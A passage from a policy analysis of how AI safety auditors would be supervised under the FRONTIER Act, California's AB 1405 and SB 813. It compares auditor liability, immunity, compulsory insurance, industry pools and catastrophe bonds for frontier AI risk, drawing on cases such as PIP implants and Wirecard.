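| PCAOB, for comparison | Every year or every three years | Inspectors review files and rarely repeat the audit | Accepts tips | Public criticism, fines, suspension, loss of registration |
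| FRONTIER Act | Not required | If the Under Secretary orders it | No specified procedure | Loss of licence |
| AB 1405 | Not required | None | Anyone may report misconduct | Removal from the registry, referral to the Attorney General |
| SB 813 | Not required | None | No specified procedure | Suspension or loss of an optional designation |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing for inspections of IVOs. Officials could ask for an IVO's supporting materials at any time in the five years after an assessment, which would give an inspector most of what they need. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer had made the recommended fixes, or track changes in risk, for example after a serious incident. The Act leaves further rules on overseeing IVOs to the Under Secretary, who could make inspections routine without going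 back to Congress.

An office that is allowed but not required to inspect can stop when it is busy or when its leaders dislike the results. The Under Secretary could also tell the developer to obtain an extra assessment, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. If the first IVO runs the same test again, it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time.

Routine inspection at this scale would take about two full-time staff. Two inspectors spending four weeks on the files behind each of ten reports a year would do 80 weeks of work between them. Congress could require these inspections in a single sentence and have GAO, which would already report on the IVO market each year, check that they happened.

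AB 1405 relies on complaints. According to CalMatters, the agency may remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. But few people seem likely to complain about a lenient audit. The client is happy with it, and the people it might harm never see the report. That leaves rivals and the auditor's own employees, and the law protects the employees from retaliation. New York City enforced its hiring law mostly through complaints, and its experience suggests that this approach may not work well.

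SB 813 gives its agency no express power to inspect IVOs, so officials will learn about them mainly from the IVOs' own yearly reports. The agency could, and probably should, require IVOs to give it access to their files as a condition of designation.

### When the state should audit for itself

Private auditors are hard to supervise, so a government might prefer to do some audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine oversight systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) to work out when that makes sense. Eight were American, covering aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for auditing online platforms.

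They scored each one on features such as how severe and uncertain the risks were, how sensitive the auditor's information was, how much it cost to check the company's claims and how few companies dominated the market. They then compared the scores with the share of auditing done by public bodies. Public bodies tended to do more where risks were high and there were few companies, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private auditors did more in large markets with lower risks, such as radio devices.

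From this they derived a three-step procedure. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, claims are hard to verify, or the information is sensitive. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. The second is to ask who has the skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently, given the number of audits. The third is to choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

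For the example developer, public experts would run the biological-weapons test that needs access to the model's internals. Private auditors could check whether managers followed the release procedure, under public supervision, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The FRONTIER Act would instead give private IVOs the sensitive judgement about catastrophic risk and give the state a less direct role.

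The comparison has serious limits, most of which Stein and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only nine cases. They assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit its conditions, without measuring whether any of the systems worked. They also did not show that the features they scored caused the differences. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to judge public concern and using auditors' salaries to judge how rare their skills are.

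Aviation also shows why a high score for public involvement can mislead. The FAA had full legal responsibility for certifying the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public auditors in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. The European Commission's evaluation unit for general-purpose models had only 36 staff in August 2026. Hundreds of experts would be very hard to recruit on government salaries.

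The state could start smaller, by having a public team carry out one of the ten yearly assessments from start to finish, at a developer chosen at random. This would provide a true backcheck on the IVO that had examined the same company. It would also keep a dozen officials in practice, so that the licensing office could recognise a poor assessment.

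## Who pays when an audit fails: liability, immunity and insurance

A regulator can take away a careless auditor's licence, but that doesn't compensate the people the audit failed to protect. To get compensation, they have to sue somebody who can pay. The threat of a lawsuit may also make auditors more careful, and a licensing law can strengthen or remove that threat.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which will probably lead to disputes over who pays. A developer facing a large claim would have good reason to blame the auditor that approved its safeguards.

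### How much a lawsuit can frighten an auditor

Suppose an IVO could do an extra $1 million of work that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The work is worth $10 million to society. But an IVO with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the work would save it only $20,000 in expected legal costs. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". An accounting firm with $5 billion to lose would save $5 million, so it would either do the work or refuse the client.

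Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, even if nobody had been hurt. Such a discovery is much more likely than a disaster. If the extra work cut the chance of one by 10 percentage points, and the licence were worth $20 million in future profit, the work would save the IVO $2 million on average. If officials revoked the licence in only one case out of four, the work would save $500,000, and the IVO would make more money by skipping it.

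### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would protect a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. Victims could not sue the IVO for negligence, and a developer that had to pay damages apparently could not recover part of them from the IVO. The IVO would only need to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so losing the licence later would not expose it to claims over that assessment.

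The protection might shield an IVO more after a worse accident, because it depends on the bill's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If an accident killed 40 people, their families could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised and sue the IVO for negligence under state law, but they could not do so if it killed 60.

Subcontractors may also be exposed to lawsuits. They would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. A small group that tested for biological-weapons risks might have to defend itself in court while the much larger firm that hired it was immune. The unlicensed firms that do compliance audits would get no immunity.

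The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires more than recklessness: the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

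Even a deliberate lie might not meet this test. Suppose an assessor knows that the example developer's safeguards against biological weapons don't work, but signs a favourable report to keep the client. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 50, the IVO's lawyers could argue that harm was never "highly probable". If the lie was instead about safeguards against cyberattacks, and an attack then destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, nobody could sue the IVO for the loss.

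Victims would have to prove both the misconduct and its connection to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They also could not demand the IVO's files until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request, so they would have to describe what went wrong inside the IVO using little more than a redacted public report.

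The bill also has a safe harbour. An IVO that acted consistently with its duties and with all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. This would not protect an assessor that lied, because the bill forbids knowing misrepresentations. The main effect would be to give IVOs a strong reason to follow even optional government guidance. That is useful if the guidance is good, but IVOs would have less reason to do anything the guidance had overlooked.

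### Whether IVOs need so much protection

The best argument for immunity is that few competent firms would do the work without it. An IVO might earn $3 million a year from a client whose model could cause billions of dollars of damage. After a disaster, a jury might doubt that a careful assessor could have missed the warning signs.

Insurance would not currently solve the problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that the few specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, so an auditor's professional insurance might not cover AI work.

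Immunity would also weaken deterrence only slightly if most IVOs were small, since they could never pay for a catastrophe anyway. But it would leave revoking the licence as the main sanction for carelessness, and an official would be reluctant to do that if there were only two or three IVOs. Victims don't need an official's permission to sue, and their lawsuits can uncover documents that a busy or captured regulator never asked for.

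The fear that lawsuits would ruin auditors justifies protecting them from liability for honest mistakes, but not for lies about property damage. A narrower law could keep the immunity for ordinary negligence, allow claims for gross negligence up to ten times the client's yearly fee, and set no limit on claims for knowing lies. A $3 million fee would mean a $30 million cap, which is within the range of policies insurers already sell.

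Germany made a similar distinction after Wirecard. According to Langenbucher, it raised the limits on auditors' liability to their clients and removed them for gross negligence. It did not give investors a new right to sue, although they were the people who had lost money by relying on EY's audits.

### Gatekeepers and strict liability

The theory behind suing auditors comes largely from two American law professors, Reinier Kraakman and John Coffee. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper" in the 1980s for a private party that can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate. If a company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares, the auditor can make the sale difficult by refusing to sign. The auditor usually gains much less from a fraud than the company does, so a smaller penalty may deter the auditor.

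Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense only if ordinary penalties had failed to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper's private incentives were too weak to make it prevent the misconduct. The gatekeeper also had to be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looked for a more accommodating gatekeeper.

An IVO would have little power to stop misconduct, because the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without the IVO's approval. The IVO could warn the government but would have to rely on it to act. Making the IVO pay for every disaster would punish it for some releases it had opposed.

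Coffee emphasised auditors' concern for their reputation, but blamed the Enron-era accounting scandals partly on a decline in auditors' legal risk during the 1990s. In 2004 Coffee proposed strict liability, under which auditors would pay for a failure even if they had been careful, up to a cap based on the fees they had earned from the client.

Strict liability spares courts from deciding how much care was reasonable, and it prevents an auditor from escaping liability by following a poor checklist. American law already comes close to strict liability for the banks that underwrite new shares. But neither the United States after Enron nor Germany after Wirecard adopted it for auditors. Courts have long worried about exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", as the judge Benjamin Cardozo put it in 1931.

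Langenbucher argues that strict liability suits AI auditors even less. Accountants and their clients broadly agree on what makes an error "material", but AI experts do not agree on what "fairness" or "explainability" means. AI auditors often have to make predictions, and people may agree on the correct benchmark only after the audit. This makes lawsuits unpredictable and insurance expensive. Auditors may respond by demanding far more precautions than the risk justifies.

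The paper also objects that auditors often see only part of a system and answer a narrow question about it, while the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply. If auditors can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they will charge both for the average risk of being sued, and honest companies will overpay.

These are good reasons not to make an IVO guarantee its opinion of the example developer's threshold. They are less persuasive for factual checks, such as whether the IVO read the release log or tested the right model. A court can judge that work without settling any dispute about AI. The objection about limited access is also weaker under the FRONTIER Act, which would give IVOs a legal right to the information they need.

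### TÜV Rheinland in court

The breast implant fraud at PIP shows how hard it is to predict whether an auditor will have to pay. PIP collapsed after the fraud was exposed, so many of the women with its implants sought compensation from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered that PIP was using industrial silicone if it had visited unannounced or looked at PIP's delivery notes.

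In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test individual devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that their work was meant to protect patients, but held that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

Langenbucher describes how German and French courts then reached opposite results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2017 that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on PIP's documents. It later ruled that patients have no claim under the contract between a manufacturer and its notified body, but they may have a claim in tort, depending on the facts.

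The French cases concerned the same work by the same auditor under the same EU directive, but they took longer. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court revived the claims in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent, which made compensation possible for thousands of women.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this kind of conflict but not remove it. It would allow only one kind of claim, heard in federal court under a single definition of willful misconduct. On other questions, judges would still apply the law of the state where the alleged misconduct occurred, unless it conflicted with federal law. The bill's safe harbour would tend to produce results like the German one, where an auditor that did what the rules required owed nothing. The EU made unannounced visits compulsory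 only after the fraud, when women already had PIP's implants.

Insurance did not reliably help them either. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against a German patient who sought payment from PIP's insurer, because the policy covered only harm in France and EU law did not forbid that limit in this case.

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but doesn't say whether the insurance must cover injured people or only the companies that hire these bodies. Langenbucher thinks the second reading is more likely. Such a policy would reimburse an AI company for a bad audit but might pay its injured customers nothing.

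### What an audit does for the developer

A law can also let an audit protect the company that bought it. Earlier versions of SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces alongside the final text, would have done this in two ways.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model |
|---|---|
| First AI version (2025) | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence to liability |
| Later version (2025) | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
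| Law as enacted (2026) | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Suppose a hospital uses the example developer's model, and the model recommends a fatal dose of a drug for a patient. Under the first version, the patient's family would probably lose if the model was certified. Under the second, they could win by proving the developer was careless, but the company would hold most of the evidence. Under the enacted law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the family can reply that the auditor never tested the model's advice about doses.

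The enacted rule applies to audits that follow a standard the state has identified, whether or not the auditor is a designated IVO, so designation brings no automatic advantage in court. The rule also makes the existence of an audit relevant whatever its result. If the auditor had warned the developer about doses, the report could become the family's best evidence.

Supporters of the original idea wanted to reward companies for volunteering to be audited. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, SB 813's sponsor describes a system where companies that opt in earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Without some reward, a company has little reason to buy an optional audit that might embarrass it.

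But a certificate that could defeat a $100 million claim is worth far more than the auditor's fee, and the developer would choose the auditor, so it would have reason to look for a lenient one. The danger would be greater if the IVO were also immune. If a state adopted SB 813's original defence and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's immunity, the victims of a catastrophe that a careless IVO had failed to foresee might have nobody to sue. California's compromise gives companies less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

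### Making insurers check the developers

Compulsory liability insurance would put the cost of a bad assessment on the organisation that made it. The AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) presents this as the alternative to IVOs. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm its models might cause. The insurer would examine the developer, set a price and perhaps demand better safeguards. If its assessment was too lenient, it would pay the resulting claims from its own capital.

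Insurers have improved safety before. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the association that still writes many American fire codes, and that car insurers funded the crash-test institute whose ratings have shaped vehicle design. One reason, according to a blog post on LawAI's site by an employee of the AI insurance start-up AIUC, is that an insurer that covers a whole street has more reason than any single owner to pay for fire prevention. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner gets no money for that, whereas the insurer saves on every house that doesn't burn.

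Catastrophic AI risk is a much harder case, partly because the possible losses are so large. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is limited to roughly $300 million. An insurer with that much at stake would save $300,000 on average by removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. That is 15 times what the small IVO would save, but still not enough to justify $1 million of extra work. The insurer would lose the same $300 million whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would have no financial reason to care about the difference.

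One fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, but insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

Prices would be close to guesswork because there are so few past claims. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, $300 million of cover should cost about $300,000 a year before expenses. If it is 1 in 50, the price should be $6 million a year. An insurer that charged the lower price when the true chance was 1 in 50 would still have a 67% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and its managers could collect bonuses all that time before anyone discovered the mistake.

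Competition makes this worse. If three insurers estimate the yearly risk at 1%, 2% and 4%, the most optimistic one can offer the lowest price and will probably win the contract. An insurer that skips an expensive inspection can also charge less. CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but did little to reduce it. This is discouraging for frontier AI, which produces far fewer claims to learn from.

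The essay is right that an insurer has better incentives than an auditor the developer pays. Those incentives are probably strong enough for common, moderately expensive accidents, but much too weak for the rare disasters the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.

### Pools, caps and catastrophe bonds

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem. Reddy explains in a blog post that once a company's possible liability exceeds everything it owns, spending more on safety no longer reduces its expected costs. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's total liability and made operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool. A later amendment added a second layer, to which all operators contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. The two layers now provide about $16 billion.

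AI developers could set up something similar themselves. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani and two colleagues from AIUC propose a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. The accounting firms' old peer reviews are a warning about rivals checking each other, but members of a mutual should be less forgiving because, unlike those firms, they would have to pay for each other's failures. They might still agree on low standards if they all wanted to release models quickly.

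A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before anything goes wrong. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors regular interest, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. The essay suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover before licensing a developer.

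The table compares these arrangements after a $10 billion disaster, using illustrative amounts. If a court held the developer liable, its own assets could add to the money available under any of them.

| Arrangement | Money available | Share of the loss | Who pays for a bad assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability for an IVO with $20 million in assets | $20 million | 0.2% | The IVO |
| IVO liability capped at ten times a $3 million fee, with insurance | $30 million | 0.3% | The IVO's insurer |
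| Compulsory insurance for the developer | $300 million | 3% | The developer's insurer |
| Catastrophe bond | $500 million | 5% | Investors |
| Pool of five developers that each promise $1 billion | $5 billion | 50% | All five developers |

Capped liability would therefore do very little for the victims of a catastrophe. Its purpose would be to make the auditor careful without driving it out of business. A bond would provide more money, and investors would have handed it over in advance, so their bankruptcy could not prevent payment. But the bond would pay only if the event met its definition of a catastrophe, so one with a threshold of 50 deaths would pay nothing after 49.

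Of the arrangements in the table, only the pool comes close to matching the size of the problem. It would also give developers a combined $5 million incentive to do the $1 million of extra work in the earlier example. Taxpayers would probably have to pay for losses above the pool's limit. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb. The government could charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, so that it didn't reward careless ones.

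Insurers and investors would still need someone to tell them how dangerous a model was. CSIS therefore recommends licensing IVOs to make AI insurable, whereas the AI Frontiers essay treats insurance as a replacement for them. The two proposals are compatible if the insurer hires the IVO. An auditor that found a hidden danger would then help its client avoid a loss and could expect more work. The developer could still look for an insurer that used lenient auditors, so the law would need to set a minimum standard for the assessment and a minimum amount of cover.
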